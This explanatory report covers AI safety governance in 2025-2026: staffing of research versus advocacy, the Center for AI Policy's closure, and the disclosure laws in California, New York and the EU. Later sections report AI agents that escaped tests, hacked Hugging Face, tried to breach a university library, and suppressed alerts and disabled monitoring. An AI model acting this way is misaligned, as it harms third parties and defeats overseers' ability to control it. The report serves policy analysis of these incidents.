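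The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer of 2026. It confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cyberattacks by their AI agents.

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the subpoenas demand documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The commission also plans to make senior executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations later. The documents and testimony could give it information that companies leave out of voluntary reports.

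The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it may be able to hold AI companies to their safety promises. If a company tells customers that it tests every model before use and then does not, the statement may be deceptive even though no law required the tests. A company can reduce this risk by promising less. But the FTC can act against unfair practices even when a company has made no promise, and it has done so against companies that failed to protect customers' data. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has gone further and suggested that developers should be liable when the agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

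The subpoenas are the latest public step in the inquiry, and the FTC has not announced finding any violation. Even if it finds one, it usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can obtain an order requiring better safeguards and regular outside assessments, often for 20 years, and seek fines if the company breaks it.

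## 2025 to 2026: the dispute over researchers, advocates and money

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, argued that the AI safety community had too many people writing papers and too few drafting bills, explaining them to legislators' staff and collecting votes. A new law usually needs people to do this work, whereas one injured person can start a lawsuit. Green-Lowe made his argument in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts that began with an appeal for money to keep the Center open.

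### Counting researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe estimated that 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates were working on AI governance in the United States, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He used organisations' websites and LinkedIn pages, and classified people mostly by job title. A "fellow" or "policy analyst" counted as a researcher, and a "communications director" or "government relations associate" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organisation did, and counted each person who worked on AI governance only part of the time as half a person.

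He left out technical safety researchers, government employees, most professors and students, and people who recruit or raise money for the field. He also left out anyone who wanted companies to make all the decisions about AI. Some of his other exclusions affect the ratio. Adding the 32 research posts at GovAI in Britain and the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, would raise it to 4.6 to 1. Counting the Center's own ten staff as advocates would lower it to 3.1 to 1.

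Job titles are a poor guide to how people at think tanks spend their time. Green-Lowe allowed for this by assuming that every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and was half as effective at it as a professional advocate. Research still outweighed advocacy by almost 3 to 1. But the two would be equal if researchers spent 36 percent of their time on advocacy and did it as well as professionals. That share seems high for the whole field, though perhaps not for a think tank near Congress.

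Green-Lowe didn't publish his list, because some organisations prefer not to be known for working on AI safety. He offered to show it privately to people with a good reason to see it. Without the list, readers can't check how he classified a particular organisation. The count is good evidence that research had more staff than advocacy in 2025, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

### Why a supporting team might need to be small

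Green-Lowe argued that the ratio was the wrong way round. He compared governance researchers to surveyors on a building site, because their work changes nothing until somebody takes it to a legislator. A surveyor who makes everyone slightly more efficient is worth employing on a site with 1,000 workers, but if only two people are building, neither of them should spend the year surveying.

He also ranked work by its distance from a change in developers' incentives. Passing a law is zero steps away, persuading legislators to pass it is one, drafting it is two, commenting on a draft is three, and general theory is four. He put a 73-page RAND study of whether AI could cause human extinction in the last group, because it mostly recommended more research. He thought perhaps 10 or 20 percent of the field should be drafting laws, and most of the rest should be advocates.

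Green-Lowe did not turn the staffing argument into a formula. The following one is not his, but it expresses the argument in a simple form:

output = A(1 + mR)

A is the number of advocates and R the number of researchers. Each researcher raises every advocate's output by a share m, so if m is 1 percent, 100 researchers double what each advocate achieves. Turning an advocate into a researcher adds m to the output of each remaining advocate but loses the 1 + mR that the person was producing. With large teams, the switch is worthwhile only if advocates outnumber researchers by more than 1/m. If the total staff, N, is fixed, the best number of advocates is therefore

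A = N/2 + 1/(2m)

or everyone, if the formula gives more than N. The second term is always positive, so at least half the staff should be advocates, however useful research is.

With Green-Lowe's total of 258.25 people and m at 1 percent, the 2025 split produces the same output as 169 advocates working without any research. The best split, 179 advocates and 79 researchers, produces the same output as 321 such advocates. Nobody has measured m, but whatever its value, an even split would produce at least 47 percent more than the 2025 split.

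The result depends mainly on the assumption that research is useful only to the advocates in the count. Regulators, judges, auditors and company staff can also act on research without an advocate bringing it to them. If E people outside the count use research and each achieves as much as an advocate, output becomes (A + E)(1 + mR), and the best number of advocates falls by E/2. With m at 1 percent, about 250 such people would be enough to justify the 2025 split.

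The formula also assumes that the hundredth advocate achieves as much as the first. If advocates compete for the same few hours of a senator's time, output might grow only with the square root of A, so doubling the number of advocates would raise it by only 41 percent. At least a third of the staff should then be advocates, instead of half.

| Assumptions | Best share of advocates |
|---|---|
| m = 0.1% | 100% |
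| m = 1% | 69% |
| m = 10% | 52% |
| m = 1%, doubling advocates adds only 41% | 46% |
| m = 1%, 100 outside users of research | 50% |
| m = 1%, 250 outside users of research | 21% |
| Green-Lowe's count for 2025 | 22% |

Green-Lowe excluded government employees from his count because they aren't supposed to campaign for policies. That is sensible for a count of advocates, but it leaves out many of the people most likely to use research directly, such as the Commerce Department officials who write chip rules. But Green-Lowe also found that many congressional offices lacked much more basic knowledge, and another abstract paper would have done little for them. In December 2024 he met with at least five offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. A few months later, the director of a district office asked him for material explaining what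 a data centre is.

A further assumption is that the policies are good, which funders had long doubted. Green-Lowe replied that enough was known by 2025 to support modest rules, such as requiring a developer to get an outside opinion before releasing a model that cost a billion dollars.

### How the Center for AI Policy lost its funding

The Center started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. By January 2025 it had ten staff, including three with at least a decade of experience in Washington. In less than two years it held 406 meetings with congressional offices and published both versions of its model licensing bill.

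Green-Lowe reported that three offices had accepted the Center's changes to their draft bills, such as stronger powers for a safety office. None of these bills passed, but Congress was unusually unproductive. The Center was also the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have funded ways to check who was buying made-to-order DNA. These are signs that congressional staff took the Center seriously, but the Center can't name the three offices without breaking their confidence, so outsiders can't verify the changes.

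In 2024 several donors gave the Center six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. In 2025 its funding fell by more than half. By May it had about $150,000 left and needed $133,000 a month. It asked the public for donations but didn't raise enough and closed. The funders who had turned it down included Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI and Scott Alexander. Some told Green-Lowe that they had better opportunities, or that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer. Others had heard from third parties that the Center was not a good use of money.

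People involved have offered several explanations for the refusals. Thomas Larsen, who had argued in 2022 for buying time, helped found the Center and left in spring 2024. According to Green-Lowe, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and preferred research and writing. Larsen was well known in the AI safety community, and Green-Lowe came to believe that funders had read too much into his departure.

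A former member of the policy staff blamed the Center's own mistakes as well as its funders. He said it had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise, and that its staff disagreed about direction. Several people familiar with the funders told him that these problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. He added that nobody he consulted had said the Center did more harm than good.

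A government-relations professional who commented on the appeal suspected that press coverage had made donors nervous. *Politico* and other outlets had presented AI safety groups in Washington as a project of wealthy donors, so funding them could hurt a donor's reputation. Another commenter suggested, though he said he wasn't sure, that funders who had invested in AI companies, or whose friends had, would avoid groups that wanted to slow those companies down. Jaan Tallinn is a counterexample, since he was an early investor in Anthropic and still supported the Center.

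Green-Lowe's explanation was that researchers prefer to fund researchers. He examined the careers of staff at five major AI safety funders and counted the equivalent of 19 people with a research background and 5 with experience of political advocacy. That ratio, 3.8 to 1, is close to the one he found in the field. The similarity gives his explanation some support, but a funder that had decided for good reasons to support research would also hire people who understood it. Green-Lowe again classified the staff himself, and most of the organisations he was assessing had just refused him money.

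Funders did not reject all advocacy. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* notes that Open Philanthropy made large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group whose wider agenda includes present-day harms. Open Philanthropy also hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after it turned the Center down. It may have disliked the Center's management, its frank talk of catastrophe or its ambitious bill. None of the funders published detailed reasons, so it is hard to tell which.

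American tax law also makes advocacy harder to fund, even for donors who favour it. Donors can deduct gifts to a charity registered under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, but such a charity can do only a limited amount of lobbying. The Center was a 501(c)(4) organisation, which can lobby freely but can't offer donors a deduction. Many foundations and donor funds can't give to such groups or find it difficult, so individual donors have an unusually large influence over which groups survive.

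Closing the Center saved funders about $1.6 million a year and ended dozens of relationships in Congress. Fourteen months after the Center's appeal, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which, like the Center's 2025 bill, combines mandatory audits with a federal power to intervene. The similarity weakens the idea that Congress would never consider such proposals, though it doesn't show that the Center influenced the bill. The Center's lobbyists might have been useful once Congress did consider one.

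### The people and the money

In an often-cited count for 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work, mainly governance. His figures are global, so they can't simply be added to Green-Lowe's American ones. If the non-technical group had the same share of advocates as Green-Lowe's, it would include a little over 100 of them.

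Figures for money are worse. Coefficient Giving doesn't publish a total for advocacy to compare with its spending on policy research. In February 2025 it announced plans to spend roughly $40 million on technical safety research over five months, which would have been enough to fund the Center for 25 years.

The former member of the Center's policy staff guessed that the world spent between $400 million and $2 billion a year on AI safety, most likely $800 million. An informant who knew the funders thought that between 1 and 10 percent of this went to direct advocacy, most likely 2.5 percent. Together, these guesses imply that advocacy received about $20 million a year, with a possible range of $4 million to $200 million. Public grant records suggest that advocacy's share was less than 2 percent, though some funders don't disclose political grants.

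The amounts grew in 2026. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. The gift matched the best estimate of a full year's spending on advocacy, and it came from a company that the new rules would bind. Much of the new money is for elections, so it pays for little of the drafting and briefing that Green-Lowe had in mind.

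These figures give only modest support to the complaint that governance received too little effort compared with technical research. By 2025 similar numbers of people worked on each. The imbalance was greater in earlier years, when few people worked on governance. There is still an argument for giving governance more of the philanthropic money. AI companies have commercial reasons to pay for some technical safety research, since a model that follows instructions is easier to sell, but they have much less reason to pay for rules they can't drop.

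The complaint that advocacy received too little compared with policy research has better support. Research had three to four times as many staff as advocacy, which received a small share of the money. Training programmes also favoured research. The former staff member counted more than ten fellowships for AI safety research and none for people who wanted to go straight into advocacy. Many people in the field now seem to share this complaint, since participants at a February 2026 meeting of AI safety leaders ranked advocacy, policy and governance as the top priorities.

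More money would not have produced good advocates immediately. Most people working on AI safety in Washington have at least ten years' experience, and the Center found that lower salaries attracted weak candidates. A funder could reasonably turn down a poor advocacy proposal in 2025, but the shortage of trained people resulted partly from earlier decisions to fund other kinds of training.

### Who gets the meetings

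Companies have far more lobbyists than AI safety groups do. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. Google alone had ten of the meetings. By 2025 the equivalent of 890 people were lobbying full-time on the European Union's digital laws, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament.

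A count of meetings doesn't measure influence. Officials writing rules for an industry need to talk to it, and the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 despite the imbalance. But there is experimental evidence that money buys access. In a 2016 study by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often to the donors.

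AI safety groups can't match the companies in donations or numbers. Their best opportunity may come when the companies disagree, as they did over SB 1047, because a legislator who hears conflicting views from the companies has more reason to listen to somebody else.

### The case that political will is the bottleneck

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, took the argument further in 2026. He thought the field already had enough good ideas but lacked people in power who wanted to use them. He drew on two years of meetings with European and international officials. He acknowledged a conflict of interest, because CeSIA does the kind of work he wants funders to support.

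His first piece of evidence is that companies and governments ignore precautions they already know about. For example, firms that make DNA to order could screen requests for dangerous sequences. This is fairly cheap, and the Trump administration's own AI Action Plan favoured it, but it still isn't compulsory. Segerie also quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who thinks about 40 fairly easy measures would remove much of the danger from misaligned AI. Shlegeris has become more pessimistic about how many of these measures companies will carry out.

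Segerie used estimates by Shlegeris's colleague Ryan Greenblatt to suggest how much political will could achieve. In Greenblatt's "Plan D", which resembles the present, perhaps ten people inside each company try to put safety measures in place. In "Plan A", governments enforce a strong international agreement and slow AI development. Greenblatt tentatively put the chance of an AI takeover at 45 percent under Plan D and 7 percent under Plan A. By July 2026 he had raised the Plan A figure to 19 percent, which cut the estimated benefit of Plan A over Plan D from 38 percentage points to 26.

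If a campaign made Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan D one point less likely, it would reduce the chance of a takeover by 0.38 percentage points on the original estimates, or 0.26 on the revised ones. Either would be a very large benefit from one campaign. But the estimates are one person's judgement, and they cover what an agreement would achieve if states made one, not whether more advocates would bring it about. Under the funders' test, they bear on the importance of political will, while the dispute is mostly about its tractability.

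Segerie thinks persuading policymakers looks difficult because hardly anyone has tried. He wants to reach the 100 to 1,000 people who set AI policy around the world, along with their advisers and the journalists they read. He guesses most of them have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. At least a third of the policymakers he met in international forums did not know that serious people were worried about it. These are impressions from his meetings, and officials who already knew about the risk may have had less reason to meet him.

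Segerie's analysis of a United Nations consultation shows how easily such measurements can go wrong. Of 1,534 written submissions, 518 contained the word "cyber" but only one contained "takeover". A reader then used an AI model to search for the idea instead of the word, and found 108 submissions, or 7 percent, that raised loss of control or a similar concern. Segerie checked again and found about nine that discussed extinction or the disempowerment of humanity. His claim about the most extreme risks still held, but far more organisations were worried about loss of control than his first search suggested.

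The United States looks more promising. By mid-2026, 39 members of Congress had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. The number had doubled about every five and a half months. That rate can't continue for long, and the most easily persuaded members probably spoke up first. Segerie counted only about three members who pressed for safety even when it did them some political harm.

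He also blames his own field for being evasive. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation without naming a single risk, because they feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA spent two weeks trying to change the text, then declined to sign. It had earlier removed the page about risks from its website, which Segerie now regards as a mistake. An official who adopts a recommendation without knowing its purpose will struggle to defend it when a company objects.

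Segerie would like at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many. He also wants funders to stop treating a second group with the same message as a waste of money, since officials often believe something only after hearing it from several independent people. This is a good reply to the worry that advocacy groups crowd each other out, as long as the groups agree. If two of them ask a senator for different bills, the second may undo the effect of the first.

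He does not want safety research to stop. Demonstrations of dangerous behaviour by AI models are among the most useful things he shows officials, and he would like studies of which arguments persuade officials. Research and advocacy are therefore less separate than his title suggests.

### How advocacy could make things worse

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, fears that early laws will lock in the wrong approach. According to Segerie, Ball takes superintelligence fairly seriously but thinks the American government is so incompetent and self-interested that light regulation is safer. Segerie replies that they disagree mainly about the size of the danger. He argues that if the chance of an AI takeover is close to one half, doing nothing is much riskier than passing a flawed law.

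That reply is incomplete, because a high chance of catastrophe makes good laws more valuable but also makes it worse to waste a rare opportunity on a bad one. Green-Lowe chose to work on Congress partly because it rarely repeals its laws, but this means its mistakes also tend to last. Ball's objection is weaker against temporary laws and reporting requirements.

Richard Ngo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, warns, as Habryka did in 2022, that raising awareness of AI's power can draw people into the race to build it. OpenAI was founded partly in response to fears about others controlling AI. Segerie thinks raising awareness has this effect mainly when campaigners describe a danger without proposing what to do about it, and says they now have plenty of specific proposals.

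His own experience suggests that proposals may not be enough. After Anthropic's Mythos model drew governments' attention to AI hacking in 2026, European officials seemed to him more interested in having powerful AI of their own than in safety. Campaigners can't control what a minister concludes from a warning, even if they offer a proposal with it. Ministers are less likely to respond by seeking powerful AI themselves if the first conversation covers how AI might harm whoever builds it, as well as how it might benefit them.

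Campaigners also worry about turning AI safety into a partisan cause. Many of them worked with the Biden administration, which issued an executive order on AI in October 2023. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and some people in the field believe the order made Republicans hostile to ideas they previously had no opinion about. Green-Lowe thought the hostility was shallower. The Republican staff he met were open to reducing catastrophic risks but were waiting for the new administration to take a position. He advised campaigners to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties.

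Segerie says that AI policy is already partisan, so advocacy can do little further harm. But of the 39 members of Congress who had spoken about advanced AI, 18 were Republicans and 21 were Democrats. With such an even split, advocacy could still make the issue more partisan. That is a better reason to advocate carefully than to avoid advocacy, because politicians will form opinions about AI whether or not safety groups speak to them.

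### Whether persuasion works

In a study Kalla and Broockman published in 2020, 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 American voters about immigrants or transgender people. In one experiment, conversations limited to arguments had no effect. When canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters and listened without judging them, attitudes improved by 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of opinion to the 53rd. The improvement lasted at least four months. In an earlier review of 49 field experiments, they found that campaign contact before American general elections had, on average, about zero effect on which candidate people chose.

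Segerie concludes that a single half-hour meeting with a minister's adviser will achieve almost nothing, and that advocates must return many times. The comparison with voters is loose, because voters often have firm opinions about immigration or a presidential candidate, whereas many congressional staff had never heard the case for worrying about AI. A first conversation may do more when the listener has no settled view. But a persuaded adviser still has to persuade the minister, and AI companies will lobby the same office soon afterwards.

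An experiment on legislators themselves is more encouraging. For a study published in 2015, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole arranged for constituents to telephone randomly chosen members of the Michigan legislature about a bill against bullying in schools. The calls made a member about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill, which would be enough to decide many close votes. However, no wealthy industry was campaigning against the bill, so the effect of similar calls about AI could be much smaller.

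ControlAI has the best-known record in AI advocacy. This small campaign group briefs legislators and asks them to sign a public statement about the danger of superintelligence. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had supported its campaign for binding rules. Segerie reports that ControlAI's only employee in Canada, Samuel Buteau, formed a cross-party group of members of Parliament who signed the statement, and that his work led to a series of hearings.

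Signing a statement is much easier than voting against a powerful industry, though. ControlAI also had no comparison group, and members who were already worried may have been the most willing to meet. The Center for AI Policy's results were less encouraging. It held about 135 meetings for each set of changes that an office accepted, although many of the meetings had other purposes.

Advocates could learn more about the effect of their briefings at little extra cost. A group that can't brief every legislator at once could brief them in random order, then compare what those briefed early and those briefed late said in hearings, which bills they sponsored and how they voted. Because legislators talk to each other, the comparison would understate the effect. Even so, it would give a funder better evidence than a count of meetings for deciding whether to spend the next million dollars on advocates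 or researchers.

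## 2025 to 2026: disclosure laws in California, New York and the European Union

In 2025, legislators in California and New York passed the first American laws written for frontier developers. The European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, took effect the same year. The American laws let developers choose their own precautions but require them to disclose their choices. The European law also requires disclosure, and it obliges developers of the most capable models to reduce the risks they find.

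### How a duty to publish constrains a company

If a developer's safety policy promises outside testing before every major release, skipping a test is a violation under SB 53. If the policy were voluntary, the developer would face only some embarrassment. The state has to prove only that the developer didn't do what it said it would, not that the model was dangerous, so officials avoid a technical argument that they would often lose.

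The company still decides what to promise. SB 53 lists subjects that a framework must cover, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting model weights, but sets no minimum standard for any of them. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because the company can be fined for breaking its promises, its lawyers have a reason to keep them modest.

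Incident reports give officials facts that developers would otherwise keep to themselves. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the problem they are meant to solve, which is that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for later laws while leaving risk management to the companies, which have most of the expertise. The report takes its title from the expert group that Governor Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047.

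### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after that veto, and its main duties began on 1 January 2026. The law's threshold of 10^26 operations includes compute used to adapt a model after its initial training, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one of a few listed ways. These include helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack by itself and escaping its developer's control.

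According to Brookings, a large developer must review its framework every year. Before releasing a new or substantially changed frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that covers the model's abilities, intended uses and restrictions, and summarises the developer's catastrophic risk assessments. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger.

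Large developers also send that office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which may be more capable than anything on sale. The California bill exempts these summaries, the incident reports and employees' reports from the state's public records law. Secrecy makes companies less afraid to be frank and keeps useful details from attackers. It also means outside researchers can grade the published frameworks but can't check them against what the companies tell the state. The office's first public summary of incidents, with the companies' names removed, isn't due until 2027.

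California's SB 53 relies on companies' own accounts, so it protects whistleblowers who can reveal when those accounts are false. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a developer may not stop a "covered employee" from disclosing, openly or anonymously, a danger to public health or safety or a breach of SB 53. Large developers must also run a confidential channel for such reports. However, covered employees are only those whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a hidden failure would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report suspected illegality.

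Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed the definitions of some critical safety incidents to cover only those that cause harm. Under the final definition, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original lacked "adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced much of the act with text from California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends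 the RAISE Act*, the two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York kept a shorter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours. It also created an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, to administer the law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that this office can write rules. This power could be more valuable than the shorter deadline, because the office may be able to narrow gaps it discovers without waiting for the legislature.

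Only the state can bring a case. The attorney general can also enforce parts of the act, and the office may accept compliance with federal rules in place of the state's incident reports, as Davis Polk notes. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to produce technical documents, information for companies that build products on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model carries systemic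 risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt such a model.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out practical steps for meeting these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still meet the duties and show in some other way that it does. The code also sets deadlines for a first incident report, which range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some injuries and damage to property, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

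The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and run its own tests on a model. In September 2026 a spokesman said the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Neither American law lets a regulator do this.

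| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Much the same companies as in California | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Main public documents | Safety framework and transparency reports | Safety framework and transparency reports | Summary of training data; most safety documents go to the AI Office |
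| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for staff who handle serious risks | State's general whistleblower law | EU whistleblower directive |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
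| Enforced by | Attorney general | Financial regulator and attorney general | European Commission |
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

### What the fines can deter

A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million, California's largest fine for one violation, in 26 minutes. It takes in $3 million, the New York fine, in 79 minutes. A European fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would be $600 million, or 11 days' revenue. California would have to prove 600 separate violations to fine the developer that much.

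Now suppose that the developer's framework requires a safety test that would delay a new model by a week, and that the model will bring in a tenth of the company's revenue. Skipping the test is worth about $38 million. Even if California were certain to discover the violation and impose the maximum fine, the developer would still gain $37 million. The European fine would make skipping the test unprofitable on average if the chance of paying it were above about 6 percent.

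This arithmetic leaves out the other consequences of being caught. Someone injured by the model could use the violation as evidence of carelessness, and customers or staff might leave. These consequences may well do the company more harm than the fine. But they depend on other people finding out, so in California the duty to disclose probably deters a large developer more than the fine does. European fines could deter companies by themselves, if companies expect the Commission to impose them.

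### The hack that California's law did not cover

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Incident reporting is supposed to alert officials to events like this. But according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the hack, in which nobody died or was injured, didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The public learned of the attack because the companies chose to disclose it.

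Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier one, SB 1047. He has a point about incident reporting, because that bill would have required reports of some autonomous behaviour that raised the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

A month after the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The changes would extend the law to models still in training or testing and require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That wording would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover agents that attack their own developer's systems. Such attacks could be an earlier sign of losing control.

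An OpenAI system tried to breach the University of New Mexico's digital library in May 2026. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general and state lawmaker announce push* (2026) reports that the university and the state's justice department first learned of it from a newspaper in September. New Mexico's attorney general wants a law requiring developers to report a loss of control within 24 hours and to submit a risk assessment 30 days before they start training a frontier model. Legislators will consider it in 2027.

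California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August, served a subpoena on OpenAI in September and sued the company on 16 November 2026. The suit relies on older California laws against unfair competition and public nuisances rather than on SB 53. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. If those policies were part of its published framework, breaking them would be the sort of conduct SB 53 punishes.

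The complaint also cites OpenAI's admission to the state that its agents had slipped out of its control in tests more than 80 times, and accuses the company of refusing to describe all the incidents in detail. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also said it had published detailed technical reports and would keep working with the attorney general. If OpenAI had routinely had to report each loss of control, officials would have had much of this information without a subpoena.

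California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000. A court might instead count each misled customer as a violation, which would make the total far larger. The state also wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company more than the penalties. No court has ruled on the allegations.

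News reports up to early December 2026 mention no penalty under SB 53 itself. A case may yet arise under one of the law's categories of incident, which covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This category doesn't require an injury. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Whether OpenAI had to tell the state would depend on how the agents did this and how much danger their actions revealed.

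### Questions from Brussels

The European Commission used its new powers within a month. In late August 2026, the AI Office sent two sets of information requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission can fine a company for a false or misleading answer.

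The European Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about their agents' escapes, the latest on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she told journalists that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. Developers can't report what they don't know, so a law would also have to require monitoring, as OpenAI itself proposed in California.

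Both companies had replied by 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against them that month or in January. The Commission said publicly only that it was assessing the replies, and it had not imposed any sanction.

A case would have to settle whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the act extends. The Commission could reasonably answer that Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them as well as of selling them. That argument is stronger if the escaped model was a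 version of one already on sale in Europe than if it was a new model that no customer had used.

The Commission may also hesitate to fine American developers because of how the US government might respond. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and a large fine could provoke retaliation against European exporters that have nothing to do with AI. Even so, the threat of a fine has already made two American developers answer questions that California's attorney general says OpenAI has avoided.

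### The struggle over preemption

While states were writing these laws, their opponents tried to get Congress to forbid them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws and almost nothing to replace them. Senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money, and two of them briefly agreed to shorten it to five years. The deal collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

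The moratorium would have threatened state laws on child safety, faked recordings of musicians and much else, as well as laws on frontier AI, and many governors and attorneys general objected to losing their powers. Its breadth helped to unite people who disagreed about catastrophic risk, so the vote doesn't show that 99 senators wanted to regulate frontier developers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act still benefited from its defeat, because the moratorium would have made either hard to enforce.

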